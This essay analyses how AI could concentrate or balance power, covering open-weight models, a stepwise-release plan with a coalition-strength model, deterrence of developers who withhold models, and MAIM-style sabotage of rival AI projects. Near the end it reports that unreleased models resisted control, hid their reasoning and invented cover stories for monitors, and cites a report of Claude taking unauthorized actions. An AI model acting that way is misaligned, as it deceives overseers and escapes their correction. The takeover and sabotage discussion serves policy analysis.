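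How much power an AI assistant gives a person depends largely on whether other people and institutions respond. An assistant might discover from public records that a mayor has been giving contracts to a relative's company. The discovery matters if a newspaper can print it, a court can hear the case or voters can remove the mayor. If the mayor controls the newspaper and the court, even a smarter assistant would have fewer ways to help. AI can make existing rights much easier to use, but it can't replace them. Someone who had the same AI and also commanded the police would still be far more powerful.

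Private companies can also stop an agent from acting. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled that a company had broken computer-misuse law by continuing to access Facebook on behalf of its users after Facebook told it to stop. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) cites the case as evidence that Zuckerberg helped close a web that anyone could build on. If banks, shops and social networks can exclude agents in the same way, a person's agent may be unable to move their money or contact their friends, however capable it is.

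A hosted assistant may be better able to act for its user, since a large company can negotiate access with banks and shops, but the company could also forbid actions it dislikes. People who run an open-weight model can connect it to any software they like, though they must set up the connections themselves or find someone who will. Outside services can block either kind of assistant, so the ability to act depends partly on laws that let people choose an agent to represent them.

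### Would more suppliers or public computers help?

Competition makes people less dependent on any one company. When Fable disappeared, its users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But all five developers in the table are American, so one government could send the same order to each of them. They also share some suppliers. SpaceX, for example, rents data centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

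Suppliers in other countries would reduce this risk. Mowshowitz thought a European model would help only if it were substantially stronger than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Europeans could still use after the order. That was true in June, but if a later order covered those models too, even a weaker European one would be very valuable.

Open weights make switching easier because many companies can run the same model. If one cloud company excludes a customer, the customer can take the same model to another and keep any retrained version. Kimi K3 is too big for a home computer, but that matters little if dozens of companies in several countries can offer it. Customers would still be in trouble if the few largest owners of compute all refused to serve them.

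Publicly owned compute could be an alternative to those companies. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Goodman points to two US examples, the National AI Research Resource and New York's Empire AI, although both mainly serve researchers. She compares her proposed "civic compute credits" to the channels that American cable companies had to set aside for public use.

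Public ownership protects people from companies better than it protects them from the state. A government that owns the computers can decide who uses them, and one becoming authoritarian would probably exclude its critics first. Goodman suggests that American states could link their computers in a federated network. This would be safer than one national facility, because a critic who lost access in one state might keep it in another.

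### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model gives people the most control, but it usually lags behind the best closed models in ability. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. The newest figures are from 3 December 2026, when AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

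Other tests show a longer lag. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the US frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on hacking skills as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A model can therefore seem almost up to date on general tests but be further behind on a skill that matters for security.

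The lag is longer for people who want to run AI at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. Smaller models can be useful much sooner for narrow jobs. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. No company or government can switch that model off remotely, but it gives the farmers little power beyond managing crop disease.

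How much a lag of several months matters depends on the opponent. A months-old AI may be good enough to find an illegal clause in an employment contract, even if the employer has a newer model. But it might miss the software flaw that an attacker with the newest model is about to exploit.

People who rely on open weights also depend on developers to keep publishing them. Meta stopped for a time, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. If releases stopped, people would keep the models they had, but these would fall further behind every month. The published estimates compare open-weight models only with closed models that companies have released. If a developer has a stronger unreleased model, everyone else is further behind than the estimates indicate.

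## How would releasing AI in successive upgrades keep power balanced?

The purpose of stepwise release is to stop any developer from getting far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. Michael Dickens's version of the plan has three steps:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Improve the AI slightly, so that the new model is still too weak to defeat all the old ones combined.
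3. Give everyone the new model, then go back to step 2.

A developer that kept the new model for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it would lose, so even a selfish developer would have a reason to release the model. Everyone would then have equally effective AI again, and the next small improvement would build on it. Ten upgrades that each made the AI 1.5 times as effective would make it almost 58 times as effective, but nobody would be more than 1.5 times ahead at any point.

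Dickens gives this perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around a developer's refusal to share. He doubts it would help if attack is easier than defence. One reader suggested that before each release, developers should try to foresee the new model's most destructive uses and hold it back until countermeasures are ready.

Dickens would much rather pause AI development through a treaty in which the major countries agree not to build dangerous AI. He describes stepwise release as a contingency plan, less bad than many others. He points out that it would also need a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and some way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules. It may therefore be no easier to negotiate than a pause, even though countries would keep getting better AI.

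He also notes that a balance of power protects only those who have a share of the power. It would not protect factory-farmed chickens, for example, because they won't have superintelligent assistants.

### The coalition test

The rest of the plan depends on the coalition test in step 2, which requires that a leader with the new model be weaker than everyone else combined, who have only the old one. The hope behind this test predates Dickens's plan. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarised a common view that no AI project could take over the world, because others would be only slightly less powerful and would form coalitions against it, though he was less confident of this himself.

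Dickens doesn't give a way to calculate whether an upgrade is small enough. The following model is only an illustration of how one might do it. It uses three quantities:

- *s* is the leader's share of the world's AI compute.
- *q* is how effective the new model is compared with the old one on the same hardware. If *q* is 2, one computer running the new model can do the work of two running the old model.
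- *c* is the fraction of everyone else's compute that joins the resistance.

The leader's strength is *q* · *s*, and the coalition's strength is *c* · (1 − *s*). The leader loses if:

*q* · *s* < *c* · (1 − *s*)

Dividing both sides by *s* shows that the upgrade is safe only if *q* is less than *c* · (1 − *s*) / *s*.

| Leader's share of compute | Fraction of other compute that resists | Attack compared with defence | Limit on *q* |
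|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | Equal | 4 |
| 20% | Half | Equal | 2 |
| 40% | Half | Equal | 0.75 |
| 20% | Half | Twice as effective | 1 |

Suppose the leader has 20% of the world's compute and everyone else forms a coalition against it. The coalition has four times as much compute, so the leader's new model would have to be more than four times as effective to win. If only half of the others' compute joins the coalition, the coalition has 40% of the total and the threshold falls to twice as effective. Persuading opponents with half of the others' compute to stay neutral therefore helps a leader as much as doubling the effectiveness of its AI.

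A leader with 40% of the compute is much harder to stop. If half of the others' compute resists, the coalition has only 30% of the total, so the leader would win without any upgrade. The same is true of any leader with more than a third of the total. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, which is below that threshold, but the limit on *q* would be only 1.5.

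The balance also depends on whether AI is more effective at attack or defence. If attack were twice as effective as defence, an attacking leader's strength would count double, so the leader with 20% of the compute would match a coalition with 40% before any upgrade. If defence were twice as effective as attack, the limit would rise from 2 to 4.

*c* measures compute, not people. Suppose every ordinary user opposed a leader with 20% of the world's compute, but they controlled only a tenth of the rest, and the companies and governments that owned the other nine tenths stayed out. The users' coalition would have 8% of the world's compute, less than half as much as the leader. Billions of people with AI assistants would still be outmatched unless some large owners of compute joined them.

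Mark Zuckerberg described a similar calculation in his essay for Meta. He wrote that a self-improving AI could theoretically get 100 or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing power. It could then be stronger than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. In the model above, a *q* of 100 would let an owner with 1% of the compute defeat the others even if they all resisted.

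Part of Zuckerberg's answer is to devote a large majority of compute to people's own goals and a smaller part to AI that improves itself. To keep power balanced, the public would also need access to the improved models. If 90% of the compute ran old models for the public and 10% ran a private model 100 times as effective, the 10% would be about 11 times as strong as the 90%.

### Withheld upgrades multiply

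A developer that withholds one model and isn't stopped can use it while building the next. Suppose the limit on *q* is 2 and each upgrade makes the AI 1.5 times as effective. A developer that withholds one upgrade is still too weak to defeat the others. If it withholds two, its AI is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as effective as theirs, and it can win. The others must therefore discover the first withheld model and act before the second is ready.

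Smaller, more frequent upgrades give earlier warning. If the 1.5-fold upgrades come every six months, the developer misses its first release in month 6 and passes the limit in month 12, which leaves the others six months to respond. If it instead makes roughly 1.22-fold upgrades every three months, the same rate of progress, it still passes the limit in month 12 but misses its first release in month 3, so the others have nine months.

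Small steps don't help much if they come quickly. With an upgrade of 1.22 every month, the developer would pass the limit in month 4, only three months after the first missed release. These calculations also assume that other people know when a release is due, but a developer could hide a successful model by claiming that the training run had failed.

They also assume that everyone else's AI stays the same in the meantime. Kokotajlo's later work explains why this matters. He had argued that if AI transformed the world over several years, like a much faster Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough for one project to take over the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to dominate the world completely), he pointed out a mistake in that argument.

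Kokotajlo imagined several projects that discover ideas, each at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can already use. A project can share a new idea with everyone or hoard it. Suppose a leader has 150 ideas, its rival has 100, and both hoard everything and increase their stock by 50% a year. A year later the leader has 225 ideas and the rival has 150. The leader is now 75 ideas ahead instead of 50, but the rival is still one year behind. The leader also still has 1.5 times as many ideas as the rival, so if an AI's effectiveness depended on the number of ideas behind it, *q* would not have grown.

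Sharing makes it even harder to keep a lead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, its rivals can use those too. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind pushing two cars. The one in front gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. One secretive developer in an otherwise open field might therefore struggle to widen its lead. But Kokotajlo thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably still gain a decisive advantage.

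Under stepwise release, the other developers should therefore keep the ability to improve AI themselves. If they closed their research teams and waited for the leader's next model, and the leader then stopped releasing models, it would be the only one still making progress. Its advantage would multiply as in the first example.

### What the model leaves out

The coalition test adds up computers, which assumes that ten can always do ten times as much as one. This is about right for some work, such as searching a large amount of code for flaws. But a thousand average chess players voting on every move would probably still lose to a grandmaster. If defeating the leader depends more on one brilliant plan than on a lot of routine work, the coalition is weaker than its total compute suggests. Its members also have to coordinate, while the leader can give all its computers the same instructions.

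In other conflicts, numbers count for more than the model assumes. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that when two forces fire aimed shots at each other, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in direct proportion to each soldier's fighting ability. If conflicts between AIs followed this rule, a leader facing a coalition with twice its compute would need a model more than four times as effective, not just twice.

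Lanchester's rule assumes that losses build up gradually, so it doesn't apply if one side can destroy the other with its first strike. If the leader could disable most of the coalition's data centres in one surprise cyberattack, the coalition's larger numbers might not help it.

A leader might win because its AI is exceptionally good at one important thing, even if it is only slightly better overall. A reader of Kokotajlo's review called this a "tall" advantage, as opposed to a "broad" one across many abilities.

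Cryptography could provide such an advantage. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards.

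Suppose a less scrupulous developer found a way to read its opponents' messages and forge their orders, and told nobody. The coalition might have four times as much compute and still be unable to organise. Averaged over all tasks, the developer's new model might be only 1.2 times as effective as the old one, so the upgrade would still pass the coalition test easily. But in this case two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a leader can't count on being the only one to make such a discovery.

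The model assumes that the stronger side wins everything, but victories can be partial. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied contestants who have no authority above them and divide their effort between producing things and fighting over them. He found that such a system can last only if additional fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone has enough income to survive.

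If a side with twice the strength gets two thirds of what the sides are fighting over, the weaker side loses a lot but survives, whereas it may not survive if the stronger side gets nearly everything. AI that made conflicts more decisive would therefore make a balance more fragile, even if each upgrade were small. If conflicts were less decisive, a leader that failed the coalition test might gain territory or money without being able to rule everyone else.

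The most practical difficulty is that nobody can yet measure *q* in advance. Standard tests give a model a score, such as the percentage of problems it solves, but we can't work out from a rise from 60% to 80% how many copies of the old model would match one copy of the new. Researchers could compare how much compute each model needs to complete the same task, but there may be tasks that the old model can't do with any amount of compute, and for those *q* has no limit.

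Developers know how much compute they plan to use for training, which can predict test scores fairly well under controlled conditions. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly in ability because of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. A limit on compute for initial training could therefore fail to cover a large upgrade.

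Past trends can mislead as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many test results into a single scale of ability. Forecasts based on its data would have underestimated progress over the previous year. On this scale, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was about 1, which didn't match people's impressions of the two jumps. Since people can disagree about the size of an upgrade they have used, a developer and its rivals could also disagree about one that only the developer has seen.

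Some abilities also appear suddenly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to predict when this would happen during training. The researchers fixed their forecasting method in advance and tested it on ten new training runs with a different setup. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all ten, and there were no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the ability would never appear. This is encouraging, but these were controlled runs in which the researchers already knew which ability to look for. The developer of a frontier model might not think to look for the ability that matters.

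Predictions of a model's abilities may be least reliable for the largest upgrades. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes attempts to predict the abilities of newer models from older tests that had become too easy. With most methods, errors grew as the new models moved further beyond the strongest model used for calibration. The exception was pairwise comparison by AI judges, though the judges still underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. This gives some support to releasing AI in small steps, since each new model would be close to ones people already understand.

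After training the new model, a developer could measure *q* more directly, for instance by having the model attack a simulated network defended by many copies of the old one. But the developer would already have the new model by then, so if *q* turned out to be 5 and the limit was 2, everyone else would have to trust the developer to report this and delete the model.

### Why the first release matters most

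Each round of the plan depends on the previous one, because the coalition fights with the models it received last time. In the first round it has no models, so if a single developer built a very powerful AI, no one else would have AI to resist with, and the developer would share it only if it chose to or a government forced it to. Starting with assistants that are far from superintelligent reduces this danger, since a developer that misused one would still be weaker than ordinary police forces and armies.

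Billions of people can already use chatbots, but that alone does not complete step 1, because the coalition test compares the public's models with the best models a developer has, including any it uses only internally. Suppose the limit is 2 and a developer's internal model is already 1.5 times as effective as the public one. The next model would have to be less than about 1.33 times as effective as the internal one, since 1.33 × 1.5 is about 2. A developer following the plan would therefore need to release its existing models before building anything stronger.

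People must also be able to use the first assistant against the company that made it. A leader with 20% of the compute might face a coalition with half of the rest. If half of that coalition relies on a model the leader can switch off remotely, *c* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as soon as the conflict begins, and the limit on *q* falls from 2 to 1. Copies that people control themselves, or models from independent suppliers, would prevent this.

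Small upgrades can't make up for a bad starting point. If the leader already has 40% of the compute and only half of the rest would resist, no upgrade is small enough to be safe. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss agreements to keep power balanced between states, including a cap on the total data centre compute in use. They think governments could verify a cap by tracking chips through the supply chain.

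### How the plan differs from ordinary product releases

Ordinary product releases, like OpenAI's iterative deployment, lack the plan's restrictions on the size and order of upgrades. Competition even rewards large upgrades, since a model three times as good as its competitors will attract more customers than one 1.2 times as good.

Zuckerberg's proposals also differ from stepwise release in how a large lead should affect the timing of releases. He wants to speed up American innovation and slow down foreign rivals, partly through export controls on chips. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead. But if American labs were more than a few months ahead, he thinks it might be safer for them to spend longer dealing with new risks before a release. Under stepwise release, a large lead would be a reason to release sooner, because a lab that was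 far ahead and held its model back would be the greatest threat to everyone else, unless it also stopped improving the model while it waited.

A commercial release doesn't commit a company to making the next one, either. Aarne and Petrie consider how a binding rule between states might work, and describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that checks how each chip is used. In principle, such a chip could block a newly trained model from running until the developer had shared it with certain other countries. This would be technically difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model during the exchange. They think countries would more likely enforce sharing by other means, and that the developer might charge a reasonable price.

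The chips could still make sharing safer. A country could run another country's model in complete privacy, and the supplier could not take it back. The recipient could not copy the model's weights or remove its safeguards. This would give governments much of the independence that open-weight models offer, though citizens would benefit only if their governments shared access with them. Aarne and Petrie admit that such guarantees are "a big ask", because the leading state would have to give up a very large technological advantage.

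## Would a leading developer be deterred from keeping a new model to itself?

Stepwise release relies on the threat that everyone else will combine against a developer that withholds a new model. The coalition test shows whether the others could win, but not whether they would try or whether the developer would expect them to.

Other people must first notice the withheld model and agree that it is dangerous. Enough of them must then join forces, with AIs that still work for them and not for the developer. The developer will be deterred only if it expects all this to happen when it decides whether to keep the model to itself.

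Suppose the others have an 80% chance of success at each of four stages: noticing in time, agreeing, joining forces and keeping control of their AIs. Their chance of getting through all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

### When does withholding pay?

Let *d* be the chance that others catch and punish the developer, *P* the cost of the punishment to the developer, and *G* what it expects to gain by withholding the model instead of releasing it. The threat deters a developer that weighs costs against benefits if:

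*d* · *P* > *G*

If withholding is worth $40 billion and the punishment would cost $100 billion, *d* has to be more than 40% to deter the developer. The 41% in the example above is just enough. If the chance of agreeing were 70% instead of 80%, *d* would fall to 36% and the developer would keep the model to itself.

Small upgrades help by reducing *G*. A developer whose new model gives it very little chance of defeating everyone else has little to gain from trying, however much it would like to rule the world. But small upgrades don't remove the other gains from withholding a model. The developer might use it to make money on the stock market or to find a cheaper way to train its successor.

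Cryptographers have studied a similar problem. They design procedures that let people who distrust each other calculate something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private information. Designers had usually assumed either that participants would follow the rules or that they would do anything to break them. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) considered participants who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies and politicians, because being caught would do too much damage to their reputations.

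Their procedures allow some cheating to succeed but make it risky. If a participant's strategy would cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest participants catch it with probability at least *ε* · *p*, where *ε* is the deterrence factor. With an *ε* of 0.5, for example, a strategy that would succeed 60% of the time has at least a 30% chance of being caught.

One procedure does this with spot checks. A participant prepares several scrambled versions of the calculation, and the other participant opens all but one to check them, then uses the remaining one. If someone tampers with one of three versions, there is a one-in-three chance that it stays closed. Aumann and Lindell combine this with a second check, which splits each piece of private input into several random parts. With three versions and three parts, *ε* is (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/4), or 0.5. With ten of each, it is about 0.9.

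Inspectors could apply the same principle to AI developers. If a company hid a training run in one of its ten data centres and inspectors examined nine at random, they would have a 90% chance of visiting the right one. They would still have to recognise the training run, which is much harder than checking a calculation.

Aumann and Lindell also point out that robbing a bank is more tempting if a robber who is caught can keep the money. In the strictest version of their definition, a cheat who is caught therefore learns nothing. If a developer likewise lost its gain when caught, the threat would work whenever *d* was greater than *G* / (*G* + *P*). This makes a large difference when the gain is large:

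| Gain from withholding | Penalty | Chance of punishment needed if the developer keeps the gain | Chance needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $100 billion | More than 40% | More than 29% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | Even certainty is not enough | More than 67% |
| $1,900 billion | $100 billion | Even certainty is not enough | More than 95% |

A developer that was fined would still have the model and everything it had discovered with it. To remove the advantage, the others would have to get the model too, or make the developer delete it. If the developer's staff had learned a better way to train AI, they would still know it after the model was deleted.

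The last row shows a more basic limit on deterrence, which is that a company can lose only what it has. If its leaders thought a secret model had a good chance of giving them control of everything, hardly any penalty would deter them.

### Would anyone notice?

Large secrets are hard to keep. In 2009, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich described an "intruder's dilemma", in which an intruder has to hide every trace because a defender needs to spot only one, and a bigger intrusion leaves more traces. A developer that withholds a model faces the same dilemma if many employees know about it.

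Suppose each employee who knows about a secret model independently has a 0.1% chance per month of revealing it. With 1,000 such employees, the chance that at least one reveals it within a month is 63%. With 50, the chance is 5% within a month and 26% within six months. A company that used AI to do most of its research could keep the number of people who knew very small, so secrets would become easier to keep as its AI became more capable.

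For now, many people still know about leading developers' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Either company would have had difficulty keeping the existence of its strongest models secret.

Somebody who discovers a secret model must also convince other people, because the company could deny that the model exists. Similarly, in Aumann and Lindell's original method, an honest participant who catches a cheat can't prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) credits the cryptographers Asharov and Orlandi with an improved version in which the honest participant gets a proof that any third party can check. AI developers could provide something similar by keeping tamper-proof records of their training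 runs. Without such evidence, a rival's accusation might look like an attempt to damage a competitor.

### Would the others act together?

Everyone may want the leader confronted but prefer that someone else do it. Suppose a leader's dominance would cost each of five rival companies $50 billion, and any three of them could stop it by spending $20 billion each. A company that expects three others to act can save its $20 billion by staying out. A company that expects only one other to act would waste its money by joining. Joining makes sense only for a company that expects exactly two others to join.

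The problem is worse for ordinary users. Someone who cancels a subscription in protest loses a useful assistant and barely affects the developer, whatever other users do.

Small alliances can overcome this when the threat is obvious. Duck of Minerva's *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* quotes the Renaissance historian Francesco Guicciardini on the alliance of Naples, Milan and Florence against Venice. Venice was stronger than any one of them but much weaker than all three together, as the coalition test requires of a leader. Guicciardini thought the alliance was easy to maintain. It had only three members, and Venice had repeatedly shown that it wanted to dominate Italy. Even so, Milan's ruler encouraged the king of France to invade Italy in 1494, and the balance collapsed.

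*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) examines whether coalitions usually stop a rising power. Scholars who thought so had relied mainly on evidence from modern Europe, which could not show that the same was true elsewhere. The book therefore presents eight new case studies of other times and places, including the Assyrian empire, ancient Greece, India and China, the rise of Rome, the early Americas and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

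The contributors looked at whether one state came to dominate most of its region and how the other states responded. They counted a state as balancing only if it tried to check the potential dominant power, and they counted joining that power against a local enemy as bandwagoning. In these cases, one state came to dominate "over and over again".

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance can fail, and most have parallels in AI:

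- **Leaving it to others.** Distant states let the rising power's neighbours do the fighting. A company in another line of business might similarly leave a leading AI developer to its direct competitors.
- **Uncertainty about the threat.** Several states may be trying to dominate, so weakening one can help another. A coalition against OpenAI might put Google in charge.
- **Separate deals.** A rising power can buy off some of its opponents. An AI developer could offer early access to its new model to any company that stayed neutral.
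- **Obstacles to reform.** States often fail to copy a stronger rival's methods because powerful people at home would lose from the changes.

New powers can restore a balance, as Russia and the United States did in modern Europe. New AI developers could do the same if they had enough compute.

The book's cases are a small sample of history, and some of the conquests took generations. But other scholars have also lost confidence in the theory. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* describes a review of four books on the subject. The review concluded that the evidence contradicted the stronger versions of the theory, but that there was still a case for a weaker version.

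Stepwise release has one advantage over those historical coalitions, because a missed release would be a clear signal to unite against the leader. Rome's neighbours had no agreed rule for when to do so. The signal would help only if the others accepted no excuses, such as a claim that the model needed another three months of safety testing.

They would also need the means to act. A hosted assistant is little help against the company that hosts it. And a developer with a stronger model might find flaws in its rivals' software and disable their AIs before those rivals had agreed on a response.

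Even a coalition that was ready to act might struggle to convince the developer that it would, because punishing the developer would also hurt the coalition's members. A cloud company that stopped renting computers to a leading developer would lose one of its largest customers, and a hospital that boycotted the developer might have to go back to a worse diagnostic system. Once the developer had withheld the model, both might prefer to negotiate, and a developer that expected this would not fear their threats. Contracts could make the threat more convincing by requiring the cloud company to suspend service as soon as an agreed inspector reported a violation.

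### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some of these problems are smaller for states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate.

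Rivals would have two reasons to try to stop a leading developer's project. If the project produced a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, they would be at the owner's mercy. If the owner lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger.

A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project would first use spies to find out what the rival was building. It might then have an insider secretly tamper with the training data, or have hackers make a training run go slightly wrong. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply. As a last resort, it could use missiles or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

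*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI superpowers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

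States can make this threat because they have intelligence agencies to find secret projects, a chain of command that can order a response, and weapons that work without the best AI. There are also few superpowers, so each knows that if it does nothing, probably nobody else will act. A billion scattered users can't inspect a data centre or agree on a plan within weeks. They can pressure a developer mainly through their governments, which may not share their aims.

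MAIM also differs from stepwise release because its threat is meant to stop a dangerous project, and a state that gave up its project would not have to share anything. Hendrycks and colleagues call their overall strategy "multipolar", but the power would be spread among a few states. They want to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, and they reject a hands-off policy under which American companies would keep publishing the weights of advanced models.

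Timing is a weakness of MAIM. A nuclear power can wait until its enemy has attacked, because enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes the decisive AI. It may wreck a harmless project if it acts too early, or lose the ability to act if it waits too long.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would require only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. States could also threaten sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors might eventually examine a site's code and report only whether it was creating a forbidden model, without revealing any secrets. These measures would work best against large training runs. A sudden improvement in training methods might leave rivals much less time to respond.

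Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Training runs often fail on their own, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for sabotage because it makes a diplomatic crisis less likely. But a government that blames a software bug for a failed run will restart it. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to know in general that its rivals are prepared to use sabotage, which would partly solve the problem.

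A nuclear-armed state might treat an open attack on its main AI project as an act of war. To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and avoid attacking those that only run consumer services. But that risk might also make states reluctant to carry out their threats. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

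Another objection is that MAIM would stop working once somebody had a superintelligence, because its owner could hide computers and factories from rivals and develop weapons that nobody else understood. A supporter could answer that under MAIM, rivals are supposed to act before then. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope states would use the time to agree on ways of checking one another's projects.

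A developer's own government has less need for sabotage, because it can give the developer orders. The order that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 was the first time the US administration made an AI company restrict access to a model, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Stepwise release would instead need governments to make companies release models they wanted to keep to themselves.

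### What developers did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, but did not release it to the public. According to The Next Web, Fable 5, the guarded version that followed in June, topped every major benchmark but blocked high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The public waited about two months for a model of this kind, and the version it got lacked some of the abilities that would matter most in a conflict.

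Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI was also releasing some models to selected partners first. This is a limited form of sharing. Partners with a lot of compute could do more to balance the developer's power than millions of ordinary users could. But partners who want to keep early access have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, much like the states that made separate deals with a rising empire.

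On 24 November, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or even to train new ones at all.

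The public had already seen some of what these models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. But the models had not surpassed humans in virtually every field, so they were not yet superintelligent.

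Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further restrictions on 30 November. The company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones.

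Detection was therefore not the main obstacle in 2026. Anyone who followed the news could learn that the leading developers had stronger models than the public did, yet no coalition formed to demand them. Much of the pressure was against release. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and Anthropic had been forced to withdraw Fable soon after releasing it. So a developer could reasonably expect more trouble for releasing a powerful model than for withholding it.

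This suggests that people who learn about a stronger secret model may worry more about its release than about its owner's power. But it wasn't a full test of the threat behind stepwise release, because no developer had agreed to the plan and nobody had promised to punish developers for keeping a model to themselves.

Other developers may do more than the public to restrain a leader. Lotz quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, a company that tried to exploit a secret model might soon face rivals with secret models almost as good. But this would be a balance among a few companies, and everyone else would have to hope that those companies didn't work together.

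On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that they said their researchers had discovered "in recent months". They said they had worked closely with the US government on what to disclose and when, and they are not publishing the exact dates. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the two companies and the government had known about weaknesses that could affect everyone else.

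The companies had good reasons to keep their methods secret. If they had published them at once, criminals and hostile states could have tried to use them before others had time to change their encryption. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are also adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

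The announcement is evidence that the company was not seeking power, since a company that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have kept them secret. But the public learned of the weaknesses only because the companies and the government chose to disclose them.

### Can outsiders tell caution from ambition?

A developer that withholds a model to prevent misuse looks much the same from outside as one that withholds it to gain power. Both keep the model's weights secure and reveal little about what it can do, and both can say that it is too dangerous to share.

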